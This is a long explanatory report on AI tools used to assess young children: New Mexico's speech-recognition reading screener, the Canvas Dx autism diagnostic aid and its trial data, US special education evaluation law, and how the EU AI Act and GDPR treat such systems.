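Suppose a child reads 60 words correctly in a minute in both September and May. In September the software fails to recognize six of them and reports 54. The company then retrains the model, and in May it misses only three and reports 57. The school sees a gain of three words, although the child's reading hasn't changed. Even an improvement in the software can therefore distort a measure of growth. If the retrained model missed more words instead, it would hide real progress.

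Willis (2026) reported in *Amira pushes back on New Mexico lawmakers as questions over reading software* that Amira Learning disputed the legislators' concerns about drift and student data. The department's statement that the test isn't generative doesn't address drift, because a company can retrain a speech recognition model too. New Mexico could avoid part of the problem by requiring in its contract that the scoring model stay fixed from the fall test to the spring one, though this would delay some improvements by a few months. Detecting an unannounced change is harder and requires recordings whose correct scores are already known.

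### Would dropping the test delay help?

The strongest public defense of the test came in October, when Casap, a former Google executive, argued in *Will Kids Pay the Price for AI Panic?* that a backlash against chatbots is getting rid of a reading screener and that struggling readers will suffer as a result. New Mexico's fourth graders have the lowest reading scores in the country. Casap also cites the department's figures, which show that the new test flagged 16.7% of first graders for signs of dyslexia, in line with national estimates. The previous computer-based screener had flagged 45%.

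If the national estimate holds for New Mexico, about 167 first graders in 1,000 have dyslexia. The old screener flagged 450 in 1,000, so at least 283 of those flags were wrong. Casap is right to count this serious fault against going back to the old screener, but he goes too far in saying that nearly half the state's six-year-olds had a label they didn't deserve. That would be true only if none of the flagged children had dyslexia.

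The new figure is weaker evidence than he supposes, because a test can flag the right number of children and still include some who don't have dyslexia. When the number of flags equals the number of true cases, every child wrongly flagged means that another was missed. If the software finds 80% of the 167 true cases, it finds about 134 and misses 33, and the other 33 flags belong to children without dyslexia. A school could also reduce the number of flags by raising the threshold for risk, even if the software recognized children's speech no more accurately.

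Casap compares the test's critics to parents who refuse vaccines, arguing that the science is settled in both cases. The settled science is about how to teach reading, and research that supports phonics doesn't show that a particular program accurately recognizes a five-year-old's speech. Casap himself says the problems with accents and speech differences deserve testing and public answers.

His worry about delay still has some merit. Heubeck (2026), in *Why This Under-the-Radar Piece of Literacy Reform Is One of the Most Important*, interviewed Amanda Aragon Bernabe, who runs an education advocacy group in the state. In her group's survey of about 400 New Mexico parents, 88% thought their fourth grader was reading at grade level or better, while only 20% of the state's fourth graders scored "proficient" on a national test. The gap is probably smaller than it looks, because "proficient" is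 a stricter standard than grade level, but many parents evidently don't know that their child needs help.

Since March 2026, state law has required schools to tell parents in writing within 30 days when a test identifies a reading difficulty, then send monthly progress reports and a plan for reading at home. The department is also sending books matched to each child's skills to about 80,000 children in kindergarten through third grade, according to KANW's *New Mexico launches $9M at-home reading initiative for students in grades K-3* (2026). If a child with a reading difficulty is not tested, or the test misses the difficulty, the parents may not receive the letter or the progress reports.

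Whether leaving Amira causes such a delay depends on the replacement. Santa Fe gave the state until a week into the school year, and a pause of that length would do a child almost no harm. A year with a worse test would do much more. If a district relied only on a computer test that doesn't assess reading aloud, nobody would hear the child read. Los Alamos avoided this by having teachers listen to children read.

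### Who could refuse the test

Individual parents had the least formal power. In August, DeRadke was still hoping Albuquerque would let families opt out, and the legislators were asking for consent because the state did not require it. Parents got results by pressing school boards as a group, which is little use to a single family in a district where nobody else objects.

A teacher who doubts a result can rescore a reading passage from its recording. Under Amira Learning's manual for New Mexico, she can also order a new full test to verify an unexpected result. But the August memo offered paper tests and waivers to districts, not individual teachers, so a teacher in Albuquerque who distrusts the software apparently still has to use it.

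State law lets local boards make education policy subject to the department's rules, so Santa Fe was going against a state requirement when it paused the test in July. Five days later, in August, a department memo gave districts a permitted way to do the same. According to Amira Learning's *Amira ISIP*, the state pays for the test in full, and a district that leaves may have to pay for its replacement. The company is inconsistent about whether the state has approved an alternative. The same page calls Amira one of two approved screeners in English and Spanish, but the company's February press release lists New Mexico among the states that chose Amira as their only approved screener.

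The department chose the test and can replace it. The Legislature could set conditions for any such tool, but in May Ortiz reported that New Mexico had no procurement standards or student privacy requirements specific to AI. She also suggested that the state might formally consult New Mexico's 23 sovereign tribes, nations and pueblos before it puts an AI tool into every school. The argument between parents and districts tends to leave out their authority.

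A teacher's power to correct scores and a district's power to reject the tool solve different problems. Suppose a teacher corrects five pupils' scores because the software mishears their accents. The software will still mishear similar children in the next school, where the teacher may not have noticed the problem. The first teacher has good evidence that the tool is unsuitable but no authority to stop its use. A district can stop using it for everyone, and it doesn't have to prove that any score was wrong, since privacy alone is reason enough. But rejecting the tool doesn't correct a label already in a child's file.

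The district also controls how much a teacher can correct. If it saves no recordings, the teacher can only retest the child within the software, which may make the same error with the child's accent again. To make good decisions about the tool, a district should therefore count its teachers' corrections and look at which children they concern.

### What a district loses when it deletes recordings

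A deleted recording can't leak, and the company can't use it for future training. Those are substantial benefits for a five-year-old who had no say in making it. But if the company had already trained a model on the child's voice, deleting the file would not remove what the model had learned from it. The company also issues the certificate of deletion itself, and parents have no practical way to verify it.

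The scores stay on file, but nm.news reports that the company deleted all of Albuquerque's recordings from the 2025–26 school year and earlier. The district had its best reading results since at least 2021 in 2025–26, and nobody can now listen to a sample of those tests to check how well the software scored them. Parents who doubt their child's result from last winter can't have the recording reviewed either.

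Albuquerque now promises to delete new test recordings within 48 hours. A recording made on a Friday morning would be deleted by Sunday, probably before the teacher had listened to it. The letter to parents can arrive four weeks later. The table compares the state's and Albuquerque's storage options against that 30-day limit.

| How long the recording lasts | Time a teacher has to rescore | Still there when the letter is due? |
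|---|---|---|
| Length of the state contract | Until the contract ends | Yes, unless the contract ends first |
| End of the school year | Up to about nine months | Yes, except for tests late in the year |
| One week | Up to seven days | No |
| 48 hours | Two days at most | No |
| One day | One day at most | No |
| Never saved | None | No |

The two long options fit the law on notifying parents, and they are also the ones parents objected to. The state's list has no option between a week and a school year.

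### Shorter storage, parental access and live scoring

Keeping the recordings for about 60 days would fill that gap. It would cover the 30 days for the letter and leave parents a month to respond. The district would have to keep every child's recording, including those of children who passed, because otherwise nobody could find children whom the software had wrongly passed. Anyone checking the software's accuracy could also draw a random sample before the deadline. A security breach could still happen within 60 days, but the risk is much smaller than if the recordings were stored for the life of a contract. The contract would also have to forbid training on the recordings during that time.

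Letting parents hear the recording would make storing it easier to justify, since the family would get some use from it. A mother may recognize that her son said "rabbit" in his usual way, or that he was whispering because he was nervous. She isn't trained to score a reading test and may well want him to have passed, so her objection should lead a teacher to listen again but should not change the score by itself. Access also creates a small privacy problem, because when six children take the test at the back of one room, a recording may include the child at the next desk.

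When a teacher scores a reading test live, no recording of the child's voice is stored or sent to a company. In DIBELS (Dynamic Indicators of Basic Early Literacy Skills), a teacher gives a child short timed tasks and marks errors as the child responds. The teacher can see that the child is whispering or has lost her place, and may already know how the child pronounces her *r*. A software update also can't change the scoring between September and May.

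Casap, who grew up in New York as the son of an Argentine immigrant, says that teachers used to sort children like him by gut feeling, without an audit trail. A scored test is better because it leaves a marked sheet that a parent can ask the teacher about. But if the teacher misheard a word, the sheet shows her mistake as if it were the child's answer. A school can check for such mistakes by having a second adult mark a few children's answers at the same time, without seeing the teacher's marks.

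The larger burden is time. If each test takes ten minutes, three rounds a year take 10 hours for a class of 20. Under the state's rule for Amira, children who aren't yet proficient also take a test every month. If 13 of the 20 were in that group, roughly Albuquerque's proportion for first grade, six extra monthly tests each would add 13 hours. The total of 23 hours is most of a school week, during which somebody else has to teach the class.

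A school could also combine the two methods. The software would test the whole class without saving any recordings, and within a week the teacher would give a short live test to every child it flagged, a few randomly chosen children it passed, and anyone whose result surprised her. At the state's rate of 16.7%, that might mean seven children in a class of 20, or a little over an hour per round. A different result on the second test would give the teacher a reason not to rely on the first score alone, though it would not prove that the software had misrecognized the child's speech, since a five-year-old can do better on another day. The teacher would also have heard the child read before the letter went home.

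## Identifying disability: an autism diagnostic aid and US special education law

The reading tests in Idaho and New Mexico only screen children. In the United States doctors diagnose conditions such as autism, while schools decide separately who needs special education. Canvas Dx, prescription software from Cognoa, helps clinicians diagnose autism in children aged 18 to 72 months whose development already worries a parent or clinician.

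### What people contribute to the result

Canvas Dx works from 64 answers that people give about the child, without observing her itself (Megerian, Dey and colleagues, 2022, *Evaluation of an artificial intelligence-based medical device for diagnosis of autism*).

| Who answers | Questions, under age four | Questions, age four and over | Approximate time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent or other caregiver | 18 | 21 | 5 minutes |
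| Video analyst | 33 | 28 | 11 minutes |
| Clinician | 13 | 15 | 10 minutes |

The caregiver answers one set of questions on a phone and uploads two short home videos of the child playing or talking. An analyst who has never met the child watches the videos and rates behaviors such as eye contact and pretend play. In the company's main trial, every analyst had at least a master's degree and five years' experience with autistic children, and had passed a test on videos they hadn't seen. The clinician, usually a pediatrician or family doctor, answers the last set of questions after seeing the child in person or by video call.

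The software combines the answers with *gradient-boosted decision trees*. Each tree is a short series of questions about the answers, and each new tree is built to reduce the errors left by the earlier ones. The output is a number from 1 to 6. According to Innolitics' *Cognoa ASD Diagnosis Aid*, a copy of the regulator's decision summary, a number above an upper threshold gives "positive for ASD" (autism spectrum disorder) and one below a lower threshold gives "negative". Otherwise the software abstains, giving no result.

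The clinician then makes the diagnosis. She can open the videos and all the questionnaire answers, which give her much better evidence to check than a score alone. But some of those answers are her own. If she wrote that a shy boy avoided her gaze, her answer may have helped produce the positive result that now seems to confirm her impression. She would do better to look first at what the parent and the analyst reported.

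### The trial behind its authorization

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorized the software in June 2021, based on a trial at 14 sites in six states. Megerian and colleagues enrolled 711 children, but only 425 completed the study, partly because the pandemic closed most of the sites. The children were 18 to 72 months old, with an average age of 3.3 years.

A specialist examined each child. A second specialist independently reviewed the medical history, the examination findings and a video of part of the assessment, and a third settled any disagreement. The people who answered the questionnaires saw neither each other's answers nor the software's result.

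| Software's result | Autistic | Another developmental or behavioral condition | Neither | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 63 | 15 | 0 | 78 |
| No result | 58 | 206 | 26 | 290 |
| Negative | 1 | 42 | 14 | 57 |
| Total | 122 | 263 | 40 | 425 |

Only 135 children (31.8%) got a definite result. Of the 78 positive results, 63 were right, a positive predictive value of 80.8%. The *negative predictive value*, the share of negative results that were right, was 98.3%. Both values were above the minimums the researchers had worked out with the FDA, 65% and 85% respectively.

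The trial's sensitivity of 98.4% covers only the 64 autistic children who got a definite result. Of all 122 autistic children in the study, the software identified 63, or about 52%. Megerian and colleagues say that sensitivity would fall to this level if the software could not abstain, but their calculation treats every abstention as a wrong answer. Software that had to choose would have correctly classified some of the 58 autistic children on whom it abstained. Its sensitivity would have been somewhere between 52% and 99%, but the published figures don't show where.

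A family could also misunderstand a negative result. About three in four of the children who received one had another condition, such as a language disorder, so "negative for autism" is a poor reason to stop looking for help. All 15 children with false positives also had some other condition and might have benefited from similar early support, which makes those errors less alarming.

The specialists disagreed with each other on 21% of the children. When a third specialist decided, they sided with the reviewer slightly more often than with the colleague who had examined the child. For roughly 50 children, two specialists who had seen records and a video outvoted the specialist who had examined the child in person. Replaying a recording cannot settle these cases the way it sometimes can when a teacher checks a misheard word.

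The trial has two larger limits as evidence. Cognoa staff co-wrote the paper, and the doctors never saw the software's results. The trial therefore compared the software with specialists but didn't test whether an ordinary pediatrician would notice one of the 15 false positives. In a separate exercise, all the participating doctors could explain each type of result, and they discussed what they would do if it differed from their own impression. But the cases were simulated, which made this much easier than disagreeing with a result about a real child while her parents wait.

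The trial also excluded children with epilepsy, deafness, blindness or any of several genetic conditions, and families without functional English. The FDA's summary warns that results may be unreliable for children with the excluded conditions. A clinician should check for these conditions before prescribing the software, because she could not tell from a "negative" result that it might be unreliable.

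### What abstaining costs

Abstention works like a review of flagged cases, with the software flagging those where its result is uncertain. It avoids guesses about the children who are hardest to classify and directs specialists' time toward them. It would also have left more than two-thirds of the families in this trial without an answer, including almost half of those with an autistic child.

When the FDA authorized the software, it listed the lack of a result as a risk because this could delay a diagnosis. Specialists are scarce, and Megerian and colleagues report that families may wait as long as 18 months between a first screening and a specialist's diagnosis. If the pediatrician refers the child on the day the concern arises, the family loses little more than half an hour to questions and filming when the software gives no result. But if she treats the lack of a result as a reason to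 wait, the diagnosis may be delayed by months. Waiting would be unwise, since 91% of the children without a result in the trial had autism or another condition.

The software now labels these uncertain results low, moderate or high. *Integration of an FDA-Authorized Digital Autism Diagnostic Tool* (Resnik, Lane and Turnacioglu, 2026) gives the rates behind the labels, based on a separate group of 261 children. Specialists had diagnosed autism in 5% of the children labeled "low", 25% of those labeled "moderate" and 35% of those labeled "high". About two in three children labeled "high" were therefore not diagnosed with autism, but a parent who reads the word might assume that her child is probably autistic. Printing the percentage beside the label would help prevent this misreading.

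### Results since the trial

Later studies report definite results for many more children. *Compact subsets of autism screening items predict clinical diagnoses* reports that a 2023 change to the thresholds increased the number of definite results without altering accuracy. *Digital Mental Health*, a review of FDA-authorized products, cites an analysis of 254 cases from ordinary use in which 63% of children received a definite result. The aid's positive predictive value was 92.4% and its negative predictive value was 97.6%.

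Resnik and colleagues tried the software on 28 children at a specialist clinic of Children's National Hospital in Washington, DC, where the wait for an autism evaluation was more than a year. The software gave 22 of them (79%) a definite result. Specialists agreed with 16 of the 17 positives and 4 of the 5 negatives. Five negatives are far too few to show how often a negative result is correct, and the plausible range for that share (the negative predictive value) ran from 38% to 96%.

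These figures can't be compared directly with the trial's. About 68% of the children at the hospital were autistic, against 29% in the trial, which by itself would raise the positive predictive value. The hospital's specialists could also see the software's result, which may have influenced them and so explain some of the agreement. One clinician said the software had confirmed their impression but hadn't necessarily changed the diagnosis, and thought it might be more useful to less specialized colleagues.

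Cognoa designed the device for that group. In *Integration of an Artificial Intelligence–Based Autism Diagnostic Device*, Sohl, Linstead and colleagues (2025) studied its use in primary care and note that clinicians don't need specialist training to administer it. According to Resnik and colleagues' summary of the study, families got a diagnosis several months sooner than at nearby specialty centers. The clinicians who gain the most from the software therefore also have the least experience to draw on when its answer is wrong.

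### Updates without a new application

FDA (2022) placed autism diagnosis aids in a class of devices that must meet special controls. Manufacturers must test the aids against a reference diagnosis, show that the intended users can operate them correctly, and state on the label that they are not stand-alone diagnostics. FDA's *Total Product Life Cycle* database also lists aids from a second company, EarliTec Diagnostics.

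In April 2025 the FDA approved a *predetermined change control plan* for Canvas Dx. The plan allows Cognoa to move the decision thresholds, retrain the model on new data and add questions to the existing questionnaires without submitting each change for approval (FDA, 2025). Cognoa must test every change first, and a change outside the plan that could significantly affect safety still needs a new submission. Cognoa did no new clinical testing to support this application. The FDA issued final guidance on such plans in August 2025 (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

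New Mexico's legislators worried that a reading test's scoring model might change between September and May. For the autism diagnostic aid, the regulator has approved in advance the kinds of change that are allowed. But even an allowed change can involve a trade-off that isn't visible in a single number.

Suppose Cognoa had raised the lower threshold in the trial so that 100 of the 290 children without a result got a negative one, and 10 of those 100 were autistic. The share of children with a definite result would have risen from 32% to 55%. The negative predictive value would have dropped from 98% to 93%, still above the 85% minimum, but the number of autistic children with a negative result would have risen from 1 to 11. According to Cognoa's plan, better thresholds can produce more definite results while maintaining or improving the predictive values. A clinician would need the current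 version's figures to know whether they have done so. The child's record should include the version number with the result.

### Who decides on special education

A medical diagnosis does not by itself determine what a school must do. The Individuals with Disabilities Education Act (IDEA), the federal special education law, has its own evaluation procedure for children aged three and over. The regulations are in *Evaluations and Reevaluations* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal rules. None of the sections on evaluation mentions AI.

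Section 300.304 requires schools to use a variety of assessment methods and to include information from the parent. Schools may not use any single measure as the sole criterion for deciding whether a child has a disability or what education she needs. Congress wrote the same prohibition into the statute, as the Department of Education's *Section 1414 (b) (2)* shows. The people who administer the assessments must be trained and knowledgeable, follow the producer's instructions, and use each assessment only for purposes for which it is valid.

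Unlike the Massachusetts guidance, the federal rules also require people to make the decision. Under section 300.306, a group of qualified professionals and the parent decide whether the child has a disability. They must first carefully consider information that includes test results, the parent's account and teachers' recommendations.

The parent is a full member of the group but cannot veto its finding. In its commentary on the 2006 regulations, the Department of Education said the group should work toward consensus, but the public agency, normally the school district, has ultimate responsibility. A parent who disagrees must receive written notice and can ask for an impartial hearing.

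If a doctor has diagnosed autism with the help of Canvas Dx, the group should treat the diagnosis as evidence. The group still has to decide whether the child meets the law's definition of disability and what she needs at school. A child with a diagnosis may not need special education, and these sections don't require a child to have a doctor's diagnosis to get it.

The group should also avoid counting the same evidence twice. If a file contains a positive Canvas Dx result, the mother's questionnaire and the pediatrician's questionnaire, the three are not independent sources, because the software computed its result partly from the questionnaires. A teacher's observations or a separate test would add much more.

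Section 300.304 also requires that, when a child has impaired speaking skills, test results reflect the ability the test is meant to measure and not the impairment. A reading score from software that counts "wabbit" for "rabbit" as an error would fail that standard if a school used it to evaluate the child for special education.

### When the screener and the teacher disagree

Leila, the hypothetical kindergartner who speaks Arabic at home, shows how the rules would work. The tablet has labeled her "at risk" for a reading difficulty. Her teacher sees her learn new letter sounds within days, and an Arabic-speaking classroom aide reports that she tells long, well-ordered stories.

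The label doesn't make Leila a child with a disability, and it isn't an evaluation. Under section 300.302, screening by a teacher or specialist to choose teaching strategies does not count as one. The school can give her some extra practice and see how she responds. To evaluate her, it first needs her parents' informed consent. CustomsMobile's *Parental consent*, which reproduces the rule, adds that consent to an evaluation isn't consent to special education services. Once her parents consent, the school has 60 days to finish the evaluation, unless the state has set a different limit.

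Leila's evaluators would have to assess her in Arabic unless that was clearly not feasible. They would consider the screener's result together with her parents' account and the teacher's observations, and they should listen to the recording if the district has kept it. If the low score came mainly from her limited English, section 300.306 would forbid the group to find a disability on that basis.

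The teacher's observations don't settle the question on their own either, because a child can tell excellent stories and still struggle to connect letters with sounds. If a trained examiner finds the same weakness in Arabic, the group has good reason to take the software's flag seriously, even though the teacher's observations were accurate.

The opposite conflict is easier to overlook because no alert appears on anyone's screen. Suppose the tablet passes Leila, but her teacher notices that she keeps forgetting sounds she knew the week before. A pass does not prevent an evaluation. Section 300.301 lets parents and public agencies request the first one, but it doesn't mention individual teachers, so Leila's teacher would have to persuade her school to act or tell the parents what she has seen. Her dated notes would be more useful to them than a general feeling that the software is wrong.

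### Under age three, an override in one direction

Leila's brother Sami is two, so different rules apply to him. Section 303.321, in eCFR's *Post-Referral Procedures*, requires qualified staff to use informed clinical opinion when they evaluate an infant or toddler. The ECTA Center's *Informed Clinical Opinion* explains that the rules on clinical opinion are meant to encourage evaluators to gather and interpret several sources of information.

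By law, this opinion can establish that a child is eligible for early intervention even when the test instruments do not, but the evaluator may never use it to negate the results of instruments that establish eligibility. If Sami scores just above the cut-off on a language test but hardly ever responds to people, the evaluator can still find him eligible. But she can't overrule a score that shows a delay just because she thinks he was only tired.

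Reviewing only flagged cases has the opposite effect. Suppose, for comparison, that reviewers in the earlier example of 1,000 children could only add children to the list, and that they correctly added 10 of the 20 the screener had missed. The number found would rise from 80 to 90, and all 180 false positives would remain. That is reasonable if missing a delay does more harm than giving some children unnecessary support, which seems likely at age two. This approach also uses public money and the time of scarce therapists.

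The rule is hard to apply when software scores the test. Suppose a program misrecognizes several of Sami's words and reports a delay. The evaluator believes the score is wrong, but she may not set it aside just because she disagrees with it. The regulation doesn't mention scoring errors, but correcting one from a recording is different from overruling a valid result. She could also repeat the test in Arabic, since the same section requires evaluations in the child's native language unless that is clearly not feasible. If the program keeps no recording and offers no way to rescore, she will have much more trouble showing that the score was wrong.

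The one-way rule covers evaluation instruments but does not give screening results the same protection. If a screener suggests that Sami has no disability, his parents can still request an evaluation, and the agency must carry it out once they consent. Even in a full evaluation, no procedure may be the sole criterion. The evaluator must also take Sami's history, interview a parent, review his records and look at each area of his development.

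Medical records can count for more at this age than they do in school. Section 303.321 allows an agency to find a child eligible from existing records, without a new evaluation, if they show that the child has a developmental delay or otherwise meets the criteria. A diagnosis that Sami's doctor reached with Canvas Dx could therefore lead quite directly to services, although someone at the agency must still judge whether the records are sufficient. An indeterminate result would not establish anything by itself. The evaluator could still find him eligible based on her informed opinion. If the agency decided that he wasn't eligible, it would have to tell his parents in writing how to dispute the decision.

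## What European Union law requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates AI systems according to what their makers intend them for, whereas the American rules on special education evaluation never mention AI. The Act bans a few uses and sets duties, including human oversight, for others it calls *high-risk*. Some duties fall on the *provider*, which develops the system or places it on the market, and others on the *deployer*, which uses it. For a preschool, the deployer might be the school, the company that owns it or the municipality that runs it. An older law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), separately limits decisions that machines make about people without real human involvement.

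### Which educational tools are high-risk

Annex III of the Act lists the high-risk uses. In education it covers AI intended to:

- determine admission to institutions or assign people to them
- evaluate learning outcomes
- assess what level of education someone will receive or be able to access
- detect prohibited behavior during tests

The last of these hardly concerns five-year-olds, but the others could cover a good deal of preschool assessment. Whether a system is high-risk depends on the purpose its provider intends, and a teacher's approval doesn't change that. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain that human involvement cannot change what a system is for. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026) states that there is no human-in-the-loop exemption. The Act requires human oversight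 of a system because it is high-risk, so a vendor can't use that oversight as proof that the system falls outside the high-risk category.

The entry on learning outcomes is harder to interpret. The Act covers evaluating these outcomes, "including when those outcomes are used to steer the learning process", but the Commission's draft limits the entry to summative assessment, which leads to a grade or another final judgment, and leaves out formative assessment. Preschools rarely give grades, so under this reading the entry would not cover most of their tools.

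The Commission's view has some merit, since otherwise every counting game that gets harder when a child does well might be high-risk. But a screener that sends a child to extra reading practice does steer her learning in the ordinary sense. The draft mentions recommending remedial modules as one use of an evaluation, shortly before it excludes adaptive learning systems. The guidelines are not binding, as the law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

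AI used mainly to train teachers falls outside the education list, according to the Commission's draft. If an employer used classroom ratings to evaluate staff, the Act's employment list could apply instead.

### Whether nurseries and preschools count

The Act refers to educational institutions "at all levels" but doesn't define them or mention nurseries. In the Commission's draft, the phrase covers formal and non-formal early childhood education in public and private institutions, with no limit on the children's age. According to the draft, education authorities "or equivalent authorities" normally accredit such institutions.

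A French *école maternelle*, which takes children from the age of three, is a school and is clearly covered. A French crèche takes younger children and answers to health and family services, so its position depends on whether those services count as "equivalent authorities". A childminder who looks after three toddlers at home is even harder to call an institution.

The high-risk list probably covers a crèche that follows a program meant to promote learning, because the text sets no minimum age and a wrong label does the same harm whichever ministry is responsible for the crèche. Someone could still argue that crèches are excluded because the list is exhaustive and care is not education. The wording comes close to settling the question for preschools, but for crèches it remains a matter of interpretation.

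### The exceptions, and why profiling removes them

Under Article 6(3), a system on the list can still be exempt from the high-risk rules if it performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of a completed human activity, detects patterns in past decisions without replacing human judgment, or prepares for an assessment that someone else will make.

Sorting preschool applications by age group is a narrow procedural task, but under the Commission's draft, attaching a score or ranking to the data is not. Translating a family's documents before a placement meeting is preparatory, but recommending a placement is not, because a specific recommendation influences the decision. A tool that detects a sudden drop in one teacher's ratings could meet the condition on patterns, provided a person properly reviews what it finds. The Commission wants this review to be "meaningful and comprehensive",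 which means the reviewer considers the evidence behind the original judgment as well as the software's alert.

None of the exceptions applies if the system *profiles* people. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as health, behavior or likely performance. The text of this rule is settled. The exceptions are for software that plays no part in judging an individual, and profiling is such a judgment.

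If Leila, the Arabic-speaking kindergartner, took her reading test in a European preschool, the software would almost certainly be profiling her, because it would automatically process her voice to estimate her reading ability and her risk of difficulty. If the test is on the Annex III list, its provider couldn't avoid the high-risk classification by calling the test "preparatory".

The boundary is less clear for simpler tools. The Commission's draft treats assigning pupils to schools by address and family circumstances as profiling, but allows an exception for a program that averages a pupil's grades.

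Providers judge for themselves whether an exception applies. They must document their reasons and register the system in a public EU database. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), which amended the Act, kept this registration requirement but simplified it. A preschool can therefore look up a product before buying it and ask the provider why it claimed an exception.

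### Article 14, item by item

Article 14 is mainly a duty on the provider, which must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. "As appropriate and proportionate", the people who oversee it must be able to do five things:

1. *Understand the system's abilities and limits, and watch for faults.* Leila's teacher would need to know how well the software recognizes the speech of five-year-olds who speak Arabic at home. Article 13 requires the provider's instructions to give performance for particular groups where appropriate.
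2. *Remain aware of automation bias.* A warning in the manual and some training might satisfy the words of this item. Whether they change what a tired teacher does is a question for experiments.
3. *Interpret the output correctly.* A bare "at risk" label, with no threshold and no account of which answers led to it, would make this difficult.
4. *Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output.* The "or" could matter. A provider might argue that a teacher who can ignore a wrong letter-sound score doesn't need a way to correct it, although the wrong score would then stay in the child's file.
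5. *Intervene in the system or stop it safely.* In a reading test, this could mean pausing when the microphone fails.

The text requires that people can do these things. It does not require a person to approve every child's result before it takes effect. Article 14 requires two people to verify a result separately only when a system identifies people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. For a preschool screener, reviewing flagged cases and sampling the rest might comply if this was proportionate to the risk. This is an interpretation, and the Commission had not yet explained how it reads the article. According to Open Legal Blog Archive's *High-risk AI system guidance published* (2026), the Commission's draft guidance covers only classification, and guidance on the duties themselves is to follow.

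### Who must do what

| Duty for a high-risk system | Who must do it | Article |
|---|---|---|
| Design it for oversight and automatic logging, and explain its limits | Provider | 12–14 |
| Assign oversight to suitable people | Deployer | 26 |
| Keep the logs under its control for at least six months | Provider and deployer | 19, 26 |
| Tell people that the system helps make decisions about them | Deployer | 26 |
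| Register its use of the system | Deployer that is a public authority | 49 |
| Assess the effects on fundamental rights before first use | Public body, or private body providing a public service | 27 |
| Explain the system's role in a decision | Deployer | 86 |

The people who oversee the system must have "the necessary competence, training and authority", and the deployer must support them. A teacher who has completed the training but can't change a label lacks authority. A town hall official who can change it may lack competence, since they may never have taught a four-year-old. The Act doesn't specify whether "support" includes paid time, which is probably what a teacher with 23 results to check needs most.

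This requirement is stricter than the Act's general rule on AI literacy, which the 2026 amendments softened. According to the recitals, organizations originally had to ensure that their staff had a sufficient understanding of AI, but now they must take measures to support that understanding.

*Logs* are the system's automatic record of events. They might show that the software tested Leila at 9:14 and labeled her "at risk". The Act doesn't explicitly require a screener's logs to include her recording or show whether her teacher listened to it. Data protection law can require a school to delete some data sooner.

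A *fundamental rights impact assessment* is a written document in which the deployer describes how and how often it will use the system, who could be affected, the specific risks to them, its arrangements for human oversight, and what it will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. The deployer must also notify the market surveillance authority of the results. Municipal preschools and private preschools that provide a public service must carry out this assessment for high-risk tools. The Act's recitals name education as an area where private bodies provide public services, but a commercial nursery with no public funding might dispute that it provides one.

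Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a *right to an explanation* of some decisions that a deployer bases on a high-risk system's output. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can ask what role the AI played and what the main elements of the decision were. A parent would have to ask on a child's behalf, and Article 86 doesn't say how that works. It also doesn't entitle the family to a new assessment, so a preschool could explain a wrong decision and still leave it in place.

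### The ban on inferring emotions

Human review does not make a prohibited system lawful. Article 5 of the AI Act bans AI that infers people's emotions in educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, and violations can bring fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

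The article doesn't specify what kind of data the system must use. The Commission reads it as covering inferences from biometric data, and its draft on high-risk systems counts facial expressions, posture and voice among the sources of such data, but not typed text. On that reading, a preschool could not use software that infers from a child's voice during a reading test that she was anxious. A program that labels a child "upset" based on a teacher's typed note could be just as wrong, but it would fall outside the ban.

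The ban could also affect AI that rates classrooms. In the Hong Kong study, GPT-5 worked only from transcripts. Adding video so that the model could infer how children felt might make its ratings more accurate, but it might also make the system illegal in the EU.

The exceptions are narrow. In its 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices, the Commission said that monitoring general wellbeing is not a medical reason. A tool that helps a clinician diagnose or treat a child is much more likely to qualify for the medical exception, but a system that qualifies normally counts as high-risk.

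### The dates now in force

The duties for high-risk educational systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. A package of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027. The duties for high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices, which could include an autism diagnostic aid like Canvas Dx, now apply from 2 August 2028. The European Parliament and Council attributed the postponement to late technical standards and delays in setting up national supervision. Legal 500 warns companies not to count on a further extension, because the new dates don't depend on when the standards are ready.

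Many tools already in use may stay outside the rules for longer. A system placed on the market before December 2027 comes under them only if its design changes significantly afterwards. According to Legal 500, this test applies to each type and model. Nobody has settled whether retraining a speech model is a "significant change". A private nursery could buy an older, unchanged product in 2029 and have none of these duties. Older systems intended for public authorities must comply eventually, and the Act as adopted in 2024 gave them until 2 August 2030.

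Read literally, the right to an explanation in Article 86 has applied since August 2026, because the postponement affects Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III and Article 86 is in another chapter. But the right covers only systems that are high-risk under classification rules that have been postponed, so a parent who relied on it now would probably have difficulty enforcing it.

The Commission's guidance is not final either. The Commission published a draft on 19 May 2026 and took comments until 23 July. In November, Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026) still described the guidance as a draft.

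### Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

The GDPR already applies, even if the AI Act's dates change. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based *solely* on automated processing if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. Refusing a child a place in a special program would probably be significant enough, while assigning ten extra minutes of letter practice probably would not.

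The article allows such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if a law with suitable safeguards authorizes them, or if the person explicitly consents. When a decision is based on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give her view and contest the result. A recital adds that such decisions should not concern a child. Recitals guide interpretation but are not binding, and European data protection authorities treat this one as a strong warning, not an absolute ban.

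In December 2023 the Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had calculated a low score for a woman, and a lender refused her a loan. When she asked how the score worked, SCHUFA gave only general information and argued that the lender had made the decision. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal in almost every case. The Court of Justice also saw a gap in protection if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, because the woman would then have had to ask the lender for an explanation that only SCHUFA could give.

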